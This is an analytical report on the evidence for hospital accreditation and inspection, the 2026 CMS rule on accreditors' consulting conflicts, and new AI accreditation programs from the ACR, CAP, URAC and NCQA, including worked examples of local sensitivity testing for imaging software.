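Defenders of accreditation think Lam and colleagues measured the wrong things. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. The complaint is reasonable, because a standard on surgical instruments might prevent infections without changing the overall death rate for 21 conditions.

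Pellegrini also reported that 13% of published studies were neutral, 5% had mixed results and 2% were negative, which leaves about 80% that favor accreditation. The tally gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. One favorable study, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), used 16 measures of the quality of care at US hospitals. Four of its five authors worked for the Joint Commission, and Lam and colleagues described the accredited hospitals' advantage as marginal.

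*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, reported a benefit in 15 of 24 studies of patient outcomes, no benefit in five, and overall harm in none. However, several of the studies that found fewer deaths compared hospitals by how closely they complied with their accreditor's standards. A well-run hospital is likely to do well on an accreditation survey and also to keep more patients alive. These studies are therefore good evidence that patients can learn something about a hospital from its survey results, but they only weakly support the claim that the survey improved the hospital.

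Two South Korean studies also found lower death rates. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died after their hospitals became accredited. Treatment for both conditions has been improving, though, so the drop could have happened without accreditation. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found somewhat lower heart attack mortality at accredited hospitals but no improvement in readmissions or length of stay.

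By contrast, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, a 2024 evaluation, found no significant improvement in the effectiveness, efficiency or safety of care. It tracked hospitals over time and compared them with others, which better separates the effect of accreditation from general progress. Patients stayed 0.10 days longer after accreditation. Bloodstream infections recorded as a secondary diagnosis fell, but deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths also rose among heart attack patients, who were already seriously ill. Because the rise has no obvious cause, the study is stronger evidence that accreditation brought no benefit than that it caused harm.

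### The randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because it assigns hospitals to accreditation at random. Such trials are very rare. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, published in 2015, found only one study that met its criteria, and the reviewers found it by reading reference lists after their database search missed it.

Salmon and colleagues (2003) grouped 20 South African hospitals by size and randomly assigned ten to begin an accreditation program while the other ten carried on as before. Compliance with the program's standards rose substantially in the hospitals that began the program and stayed the same in the others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001). However, indicators of quality of care showed little corresponding improvement.

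The trial is weaker evidence against accreditation than it may seem. The researchers dropped four of their 12 quality indicators because the data were too hard to collect. The four included surgical wound infections and newborn deaths, which matter more to patients than most things an accreditor measures. With ten hospitals in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. But it does show that a hospital can greatly improve on an accreditor's checklist before anyone can detect a difference in care.

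A more recent trial in Tanzania is less informative about inspection. In *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned health facilities to a stepwise certification program. The program combined assessments with mentoring, training and access to loans, so even a clear result could not isolate the effect of the assessments.

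Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has looked at external inspection more broadly and found too few rigorous studies to draw firm conclusions. *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* likewise describes the effects of inspection on quality as unclear and how it might work as poorly understood.

### What happens during a survey week

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during a Joint Commission survey with patients admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

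This design avoids many of the other studies' problems. Each hospital is compared with itself, so its size, wealth and location can't explain the result. Patients also don't know that surveyors are coming, so those who arrive in a survey week should be about as sick as those who arrive a week earlier. Barnett and colleagues therefore treated the timing as close to random.

Patients admitted during survey weeks were less likely to die within 30 days, but death rates then returned to their usual level. The hospital's written policies, equipment and accreditation status were presumably the same in all seven weeks, so staff most likely behaved differently because surveyors were in the building. They may have washed their hands more often or checked on patients more carefully, but the study can't show which of these mattered.

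CMS says that hospitals expecting surveyors call staff back to work, refuse requests for leave and clean more than usual. Some of the improvement may have come from extra nurses and faded because the hospital couldn't afford to keep them on every week. If so, reminding staff to pay attention would not be enough to make the improvement last.

Under either explanation, the effect can help few patients, because a one-week survey covers less than 1% of a three-year accreditation cycle.

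Records from a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi show a similar pattern over a longer period. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, tracked 27 quality measures from a year before accreditation to three years after it, using a random sample of 12,000 patient records. According to a 2025 review, *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, 74% of the measures improved significantly as the hospital prepared for its survey. Afterward, accreditation had a significant negative effect on 48% of them, including how often staff completed pain reassessments. The measures that declined may still have been well above where they started, and the study covered a single hospital with no comparison group. But the decline is what one would expect if staff work hardest on the measures they think someone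 is about to check.

This suggests that under an AI standard, a visit every three years would be a poor way to keep staff monitoring a sepsis alarm. Requiring hospitals to report the alarm's accuracy every few months would probably work better, because the next check would always be soon.

### Why compliance can rise while outcomes do not

This is partly because accreditors mostly inspect structures and processes. Lam and colleagues note that surveyors examine a broad range of hospital operations but pay less attention to patient outcomes, which allows box-ticking.

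The standards themselves may also have little evidence behind them. A 2022 BMJ study led by Northwestern Medicine researchers examined 20 standards that the Joint Commission issued between July 2018 and July 2019, each requiring a specific action from hospitals. The Joint Commission usually lists references for a new standard, and the researchers checked whether those references supported it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient safety standards not always backed by strong evidence, Northwestern researchers find* reports that the references fully supported six standards, partly supported six, and did not support the other eight. Even among the six with full support, five earned a D, the lowest grade, for strength of recommendation, and one earned a B.

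This doesn't mean that 14 of the 20 standards were bad ideas, because the researchers assessed only the references that the Joint Commission cited, and better evidence may exist elsewhere. Some sensible rules, such as making sure staff can find the emergency exit, will never be tested in a trial because they don't need one. But if hospitals work hard to meet standards that have little effect on health, compliance will rise without improving outcomes.

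Lam and colleagues suggest that competition for patients, malpractice suits and insurers' choice of hospitals may already push hospitals toward better care. If so, accreditation would add more where those pressures are weak, as they may be for AI. Patients can't easily choose a hospital by the accuracy of its sepsis software, and families are unlikely to sue over an alarm they didn't know about.

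Small improvements in care are hard to detect in death rates. If better monitoring of sepsis software saved two patients a year at a 90-bed hospital, no study of that hospital would detect the effect. Researchers would need to compare hundreds of hospitals that have the new standard with hundreds that don't, which is much harder when an accreditor applies a standard to all its hospitals at once. Introducing an AI standard in randomly chosen regions first would cost little and produce better evidence than exists for most of the standards hospitals already follow.

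### What accreditors miss

Medicare tests accreditors through validation surveys. In a "look-back" survey, a state agency re-inspects a hospital after its accreditor has left. CMS then counts how often state agencies found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had not cited. A deficiency is serious, or "condition-level", if it substantially limits the hospital's ability to provide adequate care or harms patients' health and safety.

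CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the final rule on accreditors, gives the most recent figures, which are for the 2019 fiscal year:

- Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural: 46%
- Psychiatric hospitals: 45%
- Other hospitals: 42%, down from 47% a year earlier
- Outpatient surgery centers: 34%
- Hospices: 19%
- Home health agencies: 8%

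These "disparity rates" count a whole survey as a disparity if the accreditor missed even one serious deficiency. The figure for hospitals therefore means that states found at least one serious problem that the accreditor had not reported at 42% of the hospitals they re-inspected, not that accreditors missed 42% of the problems. Some of the problems may have arisen after the accreditor left, and the state inspectors may sometimes have been wrong. Still, hospitals pay accreditors to find this kind of problem.

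In Lam and colleagues' results, patients at accredited hospitals do no worse than patients at state-inspected ones, which is puzzling if accreditors miss serious problems as often as the disparity rates suggest. State inspectors may miss just as much on their ordinary surveys. Or much of what either kind of inspector cites, even if it looks serious on a form, may have little to do with whether patients survive the next 30 days. Either explanation would be a reason to doubt that inspectors will catch badly managed AI.

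CMS suspended look-back surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic and has not resumed them, so its best measure of accreditors' accuracy is now seven years out of date. Since 2018 it has been piloting the replacement, in which state inspectors observe accreditors at work. Accreditors with unacceptable scores will have to submit a public correction plan.

When a state team observes an accreditor's survey as it happens, both teams see the hospital on the same day, which solves the timing problem. But surveyors who know they are being observed will probably be more thorough than usual, so the new scores may make accreditors look better than they are. The survey-week study found the same problem in hospitals. CMS would learn more if it also kept some look-back surveys.

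CMS complained that some accreditors have been giving hospitals up to an hour's notice of surveys, and that some let hospitals name "blackout" dates on which they would prefer no survey. It also complained that others have revealed the date by accident, for example by sending a bill or confirming an address just before each visit. The new rule defines an unannounced survey as one the hospital doesn't know about until the team arrives.

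Hospitals and accreditors objected that people had used fake credentials to pose as surveyors, and that early notice lets security staff check who is coming. One commenter asked for 24 hours' notice. CMS replied that states had reported no such impostors at the facilities they inspect, and that a hospital can check identities at the door. CMS has the stronger argument, because even an hour's notice gives a hospital time to call in extra nurses, though not to fix its underlying problems.

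### Fees, boards and consulting

Accreditors may miss problems because of haste, poor training, or capture by the hospitals that pay them. About three-quarters of hospital organizations choose to pay an accreditor, according to Lam and colleagues. In the rule, CMS describes accreditors' business model as "geared toward retention" of the organizations they accredit. State inspectors don't have to retain customers, but they can face political pressure when a town's only hospital is in trouble.

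There is little direct evidence that fees make surveys more lenient. The disparity rates fit that explanation, but carelessness alone would produce much the same rates. None of the hospital studies described here compares surveyors paid by the hospital with surveyors paid by someone else. Experiments in other industries on who pays the auditor are more informative, and are discussed below with company audits.

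Hospital executives also help govern the accreditors. CMS says that in most cases the members of an accreditor's board have an interest in, or a relationship with, a facility it accredits, often as its chief executive, director or president. Such a board is unlikely to want a costly new AI standard.

Consulting creates a more direct conflict of interest. An accreditor that sells advice has a reason to overlook problems when it next surveys a client, because a good result makes its advice look effective. It also has a reason to exaggerate problems at other hospitals, because they may then buy its advice.

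The accreditors say they keep the two businesses apart with internal firewalls. Many people who wrote to CMS in their defense said incorrectly that CMS already had a policy on such firewalls.

### The 2026 rule and the accreditors' reply

The rulemaking began with a September 2017 article in the *Wall Street Journal* that raised concerns about accreditors' performance and their consulting. CMS investigated, and in December 2018 it asked the public whether consulting was a conflict of interest. The 128 comments it received were about evenly divided. Most of those who saw no conflict were accreditors or facilities that used their consulting. Most of those who saw one were individuals, provider associations and medical advocacy groups, though one was an accreditor.

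CMS proposed a rule in February 2024 and published the final version on June 16, 2026. The rule takes effect on June 16, 2027, so it does not yet bind accreditors. A further comment period, which ended in August 2026, covered only the paperwork burden and the economic analysis.

The rule restricts consulting before surveys but doesn't ban it. An accreditor may sell advice to a facility in the first two years of a three-year cycle, except in response to a complaint it has received about the facility, and may at any time advise facilities it doesn't accredit. CMS argues that advice soon after a survey is more likely to produce lasting changes, while advice just before one tends to produce quick fixes. That is plausible, and the Abu Dhabi results fit it. But an accreditor that sells a hospital advice in the first year still has a financial interest in keeping its business in the third.

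The rule also bars an accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees from taking part in surveying a facility if they or their immediate family have an interest in it. CMS had recently found two cases of surveyors who worked for a facility that their own accreditor was accrediting. One held an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS about it.

CMS does not mention board members in its summary of these restrictions. In its 2024 proposal, CMS had only asked for comments on whether board members have a conflict of interest. The rule's definition of immediate family is broad enough to include a surveyor's brother-in-law, so it is odd that the summary does not mention a hospital chief executive who sits on the accreditor's board, which can affect every standard rather than a single survey.

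Some accreditors and their supporters argued that Congress never gave CMS the power to regulate accreditors' business practices. CMS answered that the law gives it broad authority over accreditors, including the power to consider whether conflicts of interest affect their judgments. Others said that hospitals need advice in the months before a survey, and that the body that wrote the standards is best placed to explain them. CMS replied that hospitals can hire independent consultants at any time, or even another accreditor. It also left accreditors free to offer general education, such as workshops open to everyone.

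The strongest objection was that state inspectors can have the same personal conflicts but face no matching federal rule. CMS agreed that such conflicts exist but said state laws already deal with them. Those laws presumably work better in some states than in others.

CMS had wanted accreditors to send it a declaration of interests from every surveyor each year. After complaints about the burden and privacy, it will instead have accreditors keep the declarations and provide them on request and when applying for approval.

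Not all accreditors are resisting the rule. AAAHC, which accredits outpatient care, relayed a report that the rule came as no surprise and that some organizations had already begun to change their processes. Accreditors can adapt fairly easily because the rule changes when they may sell advice and lets hospitals continue to choose, pay and replace their accreditors.

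## Accreditation of imaging centers and laboratories that use AI

In medical imaging, accreditors can measure something better than the policies and records that hospital surveyors mostly check. For example, a facility can count how often its software correctly identifies whether a head scan shows a bleed. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which has more than 40,000 members, plans to look for this kind of count. On December 1, 2026, it announced an accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI, which will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027.

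### From attestation to accreditation

The ACR has run accreditation programs since 1966, and it usually waits until a technology is widespread before writing one. In March 2025 its leaders explained why AI wasn't ready for a program. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reports that the ACR first needs enough practices using a technology to know what good performance looks like, and enough experts to act as reviewers. Before accrediting facilities for a type of work, it must also adopt a practice parameter, its term for a formal statement of how to do that work well.

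As a first step, the ACR launched a recognition program called ARCH-AI in June 2024. Facilities earn recognition by "attesting to" compliance with the program's principles (ACR, 2024). The criteria cover mostly the same topics as the later accreditation program, but *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes them as intentionally not prescriptive, so each facility decides what counts as enough testing or monitoring. Two of the three writers work for the ACR, and the third chaired the committee that wrote the ACR's practice parameter.

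ARCH-AI spread quickly. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, 22 health systems with 965 facilities joined, and more than 50 other systems were preparing to join. By contrast, only one health system is known to hold the Joint Commission's AI certification. ARCH-AI has had two more years to grow, but it is also much easier to join, because participants only have to sign a statement, not show a reviewer their test data.

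The ACR wrote the practice parameter with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ACR's Council approved it in May 2026, and it took effect on October 1. The ACR expects to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation is running. Facilities that now hold the ARCH-AI badge would then have to pass the new review to have ACR recognition for their use of AI.

### What a facility has to show

Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) lists what the program will assess: governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities will also keep an inventory of their AI tools. The program builds on the practice parameter, and the text that went to the ACR Council goes into more detail:

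- Inventory. The facility lists every AI tool in use, with its version, its intended use and patients, the results of local tests, and records of who has had training.
- Governance. A group that includes at least one imaging physician approves tools and keeps minutes. Anyone who asks for a particular tool should stay out of the decision on it.
- Security. The facility encrypts data, limits access to approved users and devices, logs what data the tools read, and plans how to work without AI during an outage.
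- Local acceptance testing. Physicians check each tool on the facility's own scans, against measures agreed in advance.
- Training. Physicians learn a tool's limits before using it, and train again after every new version or change of use.
- Continuous monitoring. The facility tracks accuracy over time and for different groups of patients, records when physicians overrule the tool, and decides who can switch it off.

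The parameter is more specific than the Joint Commission's guidance, particularly on testing and on withdrawing a tool, but it is not binding on its own. Its preamble describes it as educational and cautions against using it in malpractice suits. Courts have not settled how much weight such documents carry. In 2003 an Arizona appeals judge wrote that specialty guidelines are useful for deciding what care a patient is owed, but in 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an ACR standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. Accreditation would give the parameter more force, because a facility that ignored it could fail a review.

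The ACR parameter reflects its writers' professional interests as well as concern for patients. It recommends that only a "qualified end-user" operate an AI tool, which it defines as a licensed physician who could do the same work without the tool. This is a sensible safeguard while tools still make mistakes that only an expert would notice. It also benefits the ACR's members, because a facility that follows the recommendation cannot replace a radiologist with software.

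### Testing a tool on local scans

Local acceptance testing shows whether a tool works as well as expected on a facility's own patients and scanners. The facility can run the test on a separate system before the tool goes live, or let a few physicians try the tool first.

Suppose an imaging center wants software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The vendor reports a sensitivity of 95%, meaning the software flags 95 of every 100 scans that show a bleed. Two radiologists read 200 of the center's past scans without seeing the software's output and agree that 40 show a bleed and 160 don't. Before running the software, the center decides to accept a sensitivity of 90% or more.

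The software flags 34 of the 40 bleeds and misses six, so its sensitivity on local scans is 85%, and it fails. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because software with a true sensitivity of 95% would miss six or more of 40 bleeds only about 1.4% of the time. The center still doesn't know the true sensitivity precisely, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%.

The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends much more on the 40 bleeds than on the total of 200 scans. If the center had taken its last 200 scans and 5% showed bleeding, it would have had only ten bleeds. Finding nine of them would give a sensitivity of 90% and a pass, but the confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. A facility could truthfully tell a reviewer that it had tested the software on 200 local scans even though the test had little chance of exposing a bad tool, so reviewers should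 ask how many scans showed the condition.

The misses are also worth examining one by one. If four of the six came from the center's oldest scanner, the center might use the software only on its newer ones. Under the parameter, test scans should come from a variety of machines and vary in image quality, which makes such patterns easier to find.

False alarms need a separate calculation. Suppose the software wrongly flags eight of the 160 scans without a bleed, or 5%. Of the 42 scans it flags, 34 show a bleed, so 81% of its alarms are correct. But the center chose its sample so that 20% of the scans showed a bleed. If only 2% of everyday scans do, then 1,000 scans will include 20 bleeds, and the software will flag 17 of them along with 49 scans that have no bleed. Only about a quarter of the alarms will be correct, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

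Coombs and colleagues say a condition is often rarer at a facility than in the data that supported a tool's clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ACR's online catalog of cleared tools now includes a calculator that predicts how a product will perform at a given local rate of the condition. A small center could use it before paying to test a product.

The parameter lets each facility set its own pass mark. In the example, a center that wanted the software could have set the mark at 80% and passed the same tool. An accreditor that checks only whether a facility met its own mark would therefore reward low ones. The ACR could use the pilot sites to collect the marks that facilities choose and publish a reasonable minimum for common uses.

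### Monitoring a tool in daily use

A test before launch can't detect a problem that begins later, for example when an upgrade to a scanner changes how its images look. In late 2024 the ACR introduced a registry called Assess-AI to track AI tools in use. A facility sends the registry the tool's output for each scan, the radiologist's written report with identifying details removed, and information about the scan and the scanner. A language model extracts from the report whether the radiologist found the condition. The registry then calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agreed. The facility can follow this figure over time, compare it with the national average for the same kind of tool, and open the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed. ACR (2026) lists a dozen uses that the registry covers, including detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and neck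 fractures.

The registry's agreement rate can overstate a tool's accuracy. The radiologist may have seen the tool's output before writing the report. If the software misses a small bleed and the radiologist, reassured by the lack of an alert, misses it too, the registry counts the case as a success. Radiologists who trusted the software too much would therefore raise its score. The rate can also be misleadingly high when a condition is rare. If 2% of scans show a bleed, software that never flagged anything would agree with an accurate radiologist 98% of the time. The registry is likely to be good at detecting changes, such as a drop in agreement after an upgrade, but poor at showing how many cases both the tool and the radiologist missed. To find those cases, a facility would need to have some scans read again by someone who hasn't seen either result.

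The ACR writes the monitoring standard, runs Assess-AI, the registry that the standard gives as an example of how to meet it, and will judge whether facilities comply. Contributing to Assess-AI is already one of the criteria for ARCH-AI. This arrangement is convenient because thousands of facilities already send data to other ACR registries, and it gives the ACR data that no hospital accreditor has. But the accreditation program should accept other registries of similar quality, or the ACR will have a financial reason to write monitoring rules that only its own product meets easily.

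### How far the Medicare payment rule reaches

The ACR has an advantage over hospital accreditors because many of its customers can get Medicare payment only through accreditation. This requirement has applied to doctors' offices as well as independent imaging centers since January 2012. *Medicare Imaging Accreditation* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the number of suppliers each approved accreditor covered in early 2013: 6,855 for the ACR, 8,491 for the Intersocietal Accreditation Commission and 98 for the Joint Commission.

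CMS also left accreditors to set the standards. ACR's *The Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act (MIPPA)* (2024) quotes CMS as saying that it proposed no substantive standards of its own and chose guidelines that experienced accreditors already applied. The ACR could therefore add an AI requirement to its CT program without waiting for CMS to write one.

Accreditation will probably do less to govern AI than it first appears, partly because an imaging center can switch accreditors. GAO found that the three accreditors already differed considerably. It drew up nine standards from the advice of 11 expert organizations. Two accreditors used all nine, and the third used six. The third did not review suppliers' patient images, though it said its other standards protected image quality. An ACR rule requiring a 200-scan test for each AI tool would add another difference, and complying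 with it would be expensive.

GAO recommended that CMS publish minimum national standards, which would have limited this kind of competition. CMS agreed at first but never published them, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as no longer valid. CMS argued that it had received few complaints between 2013 and 2022 and that accreditors had reported no deficiencies. This is weak evidence that there were no problems, because the absence of reported deficiencies across thousands of suppliers over almost a decade could just as easily mean that accreditors weren't looking hard or weren't reporting.

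The other reason is that Medicare's payment rule and the AI program hardly overlap. The payment rule applies to the "technical component" of a scan, which means producing the image, while most of the tools in the ACR's practice parameter help a physician interpret the image or decide which scan to read first. The parameter leaves out AI that controls the scanner or builds an image from its raw data, the kind closest to the technical component. The payment rule also exempts hospital departments.

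The AI program will probably start as a voluntary badge, despite its name. It may still spread faster than a hospital certification, because facilities already apply to the ACR for accreditation of their scanners and know the process. That process is cheap partly because it relies on documents. In 2013 the ACR mainly granted accreditation through an online application and a review of the supplier's documents, and charged $1,800 to $2,400 per machine. The Joint Commission visited every applicant and charged $8,740 to $14,890 per facility. Document review can work well for test results, since a statistician can judge a validation study without a site visit, but it can't replace interviews with staff.

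### The mammography precedent

Mammography, X-ray imaging of the breast, provides the best evidence of what happens when an ACR program becomes compulsory. The ACR began accrediting mammography facilities in August 1987. *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (Johnson, 1998), a report by Congress's research service, describes how little the program achieved while it was voluntary. Fewer than half of facilities met the ACR's standards. Of those applying for the first time, 28% failed, although they had presumably expected to pass. Reporters for the television program *Prime Time Live* found that half the facilities they visited falsely claimed to be accredited.

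Medicare had standards for the mammograms it paid for, but at first required only a signed statement that a facility met them. ARCH-AI works in essentially the same way today. Michigan passed a law in 1989 and sent inspectors to test the machines. The share of machines that failed an image test dropped from 34% to 16%, but 11% of the machines that already had accreditation failed when the state reinspected them.

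Congress responded with the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. From October 1994, almost every facility needed accreditation and an FDA certificate to operate legally, whether or not it billed Medicare. The FDA based its first rules largely on the ACR's program, so the standards changed less than the consequences of failing to meet them. Facilities had to renew accreditation every three years by submitting real mammograms and test images, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). Each year, a physicist also had to evaluate each facility and a government-approved inspector had to visit it. The FDA could fine facilities up to $10,000 a day or shut them down.

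During the visit, the inspector ran a "phantom" test. A phantom is a plastic block that stands in for a breast and contains objects that imitate six fibers, five groups of calcium specks and five tumors. The facility's X-ray of the block has to show at least four of the fibers, three of the groups of specks and three of the tumors. Because the contents of the block are known, the inspector can check the image against them instead of reading a policy about image quality.

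GAO tracked the results in GAO's *FDA's Mammography Inspections* (1997) and GAO's *Mammography Services* (1997):

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities failing the phantom test | 11% (1992) | 2% (1995–97) |
| Facilities failing ACR accreditation at the first attempt | 34% (1995) | 18% (1997) |
| Significant violations at 1,503 facilities inspected twice | 26% (first inspection) | about 10% (second) |
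| Facilities with no violations | about 30% (1995) | about 55% (1997) |

Only the first row compares the periods before and after the Act. Image scores had already been improving under the ACR's voluntary program, so the Act does not account for the whole drop from 11% to 2%. But the failure rate had reached 2% by the first year of inspections and stayed there, which suggests that facilities fixed their equipment to meet the accreditation deadline rather than waiting for inspectors to find problems. The other rows show that facilities continued to improve at meeting the standards, including the paperwork requirements.

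GAO also found that inspectors ran the phantom test inconsistently. Facilities whose test images failed badly could keep taking mammograms, with no follow-up to check whether they were acceptable. The FDA told GAO that it was fixing these problems.

GAO found no sign that women had lost access to mammography after 1,085 facilities stopped offering it, at least temporarily, between December 1994 and March 1997. Over the same period, 922 facilities opened or resumed the service, and GAO reports that 92% of the facilities that closed were within five miles of one that stayed open. These figures are relevant because opponents of strict standards often warn that small providers will close.

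GAO could not establish whether the Act saved lives. Better images should help radiologists find cancers earlier, but nobody had comparable data from before and after the Act. The Act also regulated how images were taken much more than how they were read. Studies had found that radiologists varied widely when they read the same mammogram, yet the FDA set qualifications for radiologists but no accuracy standard. Each facility was supposed to compare its positive mammograms with biopsy results and learn from the comparison, but facilities collected the data in different ways. Researchers also disagreed on what counted as a missed cancer. For example, a cancer found ten months after a clear mammogram counts as missed if the follow-up period is a year, but not if it is seven months.

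Mammography accreditation is a seriously limited precedent because it doesn't measure how well images are read, and most imaging AI helps with reading. An accreditor could still adapt the idea of the phantom, the standard object used to test mammography equipment, by sending each facility scans with known answers to run through its own installation of the software. The results would show whether an update or a bad connection had broken the tool. Facilities would still need local testing, because the standard scans would come from other hospitals' patients and scanners. The accreditor would also have to keep changing the scans so that vendors couldn't tune their products to the test.

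The precedent also relied heavily on the government. Private accreditors reviewed applications, but public inspectors visited the facilities, which needed an FDA certificate to operate. The ACR's AI program will start with only the private review.

### What the pathology checklists require

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, is in almost the opposite position to the ACR. CMS has approved it to inspect laboratories under the federal law on laboratory testing, so its ordinary checklists carry regulatory weight, but the latest changes to them included very little about AI.

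The College of American Pathologists (CAP) revises its checklists every year, while the American College of Radiology (ACR) reviews its practice parameters by their fifth anniversary, or sooner if needed. The college's *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) presents the 2025 edition of the checklists as support for emerging technologies, which does not necessarily include AI. Newitt (2026) describes the revised section, which CAP renamed from "Telepathology and Remote Data Assessment" to "Digital Pathology Including Remote Data Assessment". In digital pathology, laboratories examine scanned images of tissue on a screen instead of glass slides under a microscope, and they can do this without AI.

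| Change in the 2025 edition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Definition of a remote assessment facility | Staff who regularly review images or data away from the laboratory |
| Patient reports must identify the remote site, by address or code | Remote review |
| A remote site with its own federal certificate counts as a separate laboratory | Remote review |
| Revised requirements on the quality of images and data used for a final interpretation | Digital pathology; could apply indirectly to AI |
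| Revised cytopathology requirements for digital imaging platforms | Digital pathology in cervical cell screening |
| Written instructions for patients who collect their own samples | Neither |

None of these changes is a requirement specific to AI, but Karen Roush, a member of CAP's checklist committee, told Newitt that one reason for the revision was to keep up with current and expected changes in algorithms and artificial intelligence. The fourth item in the table comes closest to an AI-specific requirement. If a program sharpens a slide image or scores it before a pathologist signs the report, an inspector could reasonably ask how the laboratory knows that the program doesn't distort the result. But the item does not require the laboratory to test the program on 200 of its own slides, and two inspectors might well interpret it differently.

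The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is well placed to test the AI that laboratories use. It already inspects laboratories and runs proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyze samples whose correct results the organizer can check. CAP could test AI the same way, using scanned slides with known diagnoses. Because it revises its accreditation checklist every year, it could add such a test without waiting years for a new program. Laboratories would find the test hard to ignore because their accreditation already depends on the checklist.

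## AI accreditation for insurers, pharmacies and vendors

In July 2027, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), the main accreditor of US health plans, will add standards for managing AI to its ordinary accreditation. More than 180 million Americans belong to plans it accredits. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits health plans, pharmacies, telehealth companies and others, started an AI accreditation program in September 2025, but the program is voluntary and sold separately. Eight organizations had earned that accreditation by early September 2026, and none of them was a hospital or an insurer.

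### URAC's two tracks

In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, said URAC saw no need for an AI accreditation program while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. After President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, Griffin said, URAC asked who was looking out for patients.

An organization can apply as a user of AI, a developer or both. All applicants must meet a common set of standards on legal compliance, contracts, privacy, risk analysis and staff, and must have clinical, technical and ethical leadership for AI. Griffin (2026), in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, a presentation to state insurance legislators, also listed what each track adds:

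| Topic | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A plan for managing AI, with a yearly evaluation | The same |
| Testing | Test and monitor each tool where staff use it, and verify that it suits the patients | Test before release, validate, and deal with false findings and drift (a loss of accuracy over time) |
| Staff or data | Train staff on what the tool is for and how to read its results | Govern the data used to build and train the tool |
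| Disclosure | Disclose the use of AI and its impact | Disclose the intended use, data, testing and limits of the tool |

The user track calls for local testing, as the American College of Radiology does for imaging centers, but the applicant decides much of what that involves. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC would not expect a community health center and a large academic medical center to have identical protocols. URAC would instead ask each applicant how they vet, rate and monitor their tools. This flexibility makes the program feasible for a small pharmacy, but an applicant with modest plans may have less to prove.

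URAC removes applicants' names before an independent board reviews their applications, so that size and reputation don't affect the decision. This protects against favoritism toward famous companies, but not against leniency toward all applicants, who are still URAC's customers. URAC sells no consulting, so it avoids one conflict of interest that CMS found among hospital accreditors.

### Which organizations volunteered

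URAC named the first three holders of its AI accreditation on August 3, 2026. Guidehealth uses AI to connect patients with care programs and to support the nurses who manage their care. RediMinds, a consulting firm, uses AI in a center that resolves payment disputes between insurers and medical providers. SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, uses AI in its daily operations. Guidehealth and RediMinds qualified as both developers and users, and SandsRx only as a user, according to Raths, in *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation*.

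By September 4, URAC counted eight accreditation holders, after adding DrRx, Hive Solutions, Managed Medical Review Organization, Pharmesol and TimelyCare. It does not appear to have announced any more by early December. URAC called the program one of the fastest-adopted in its history, which suggests its new programs usually start small.

Most of these companies sell technology or services to other organizations, such as insurers, pharmacies or colleges. They have a commercial reason to seek the seal voluntarily, and URAC advertises "faster procurement" to developers as one of its benefits. An insurer has less to gain, because its customers rarely ask how it tests its software. Some holders also had earlier dealings with URAC. TimelyCare has held URAC's telehealth accreditation since 2022, and Guidehealth earned a different URAC accreditation in 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's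 *Guidehealth Earns URAC Accreditation in Health Utilization Management*. The eight holders are therefore weak evidence of demand beyond URAC's existing customers and their competitors.

Pennic reports that the review prompted RediMinds to write formal rules for staff who use unvetted AI tools, including limits on what data they may enter into public chatbots. The firm also disclosed more about its use of AI. These changes are modest, and the account comes from an announcement rather than an outside study. Still, no one has reported as much change from the Joint Commission's AI certification, whose first holder already had a mature program.

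### What URAC's seal does and doesn't certify

URAC states in a disclaimer that accreditation confirms that an organization meets URAC's process and governance standards, but does not certify legal compliance or the safety or effectiveness of any AI system. Accredited organizations remain solely responsible for their own compliance.

Elsewhere on the same page, URAC advertises that the program helps hospitals and other providers "ensure AI tools are safe, ethical, effective". The disclaimer describes the program better, because the standards cover how an organization manages its tools and set no minimum accuracy for the tools themselves. Buyers may notice the seal but miss the disclaimer.

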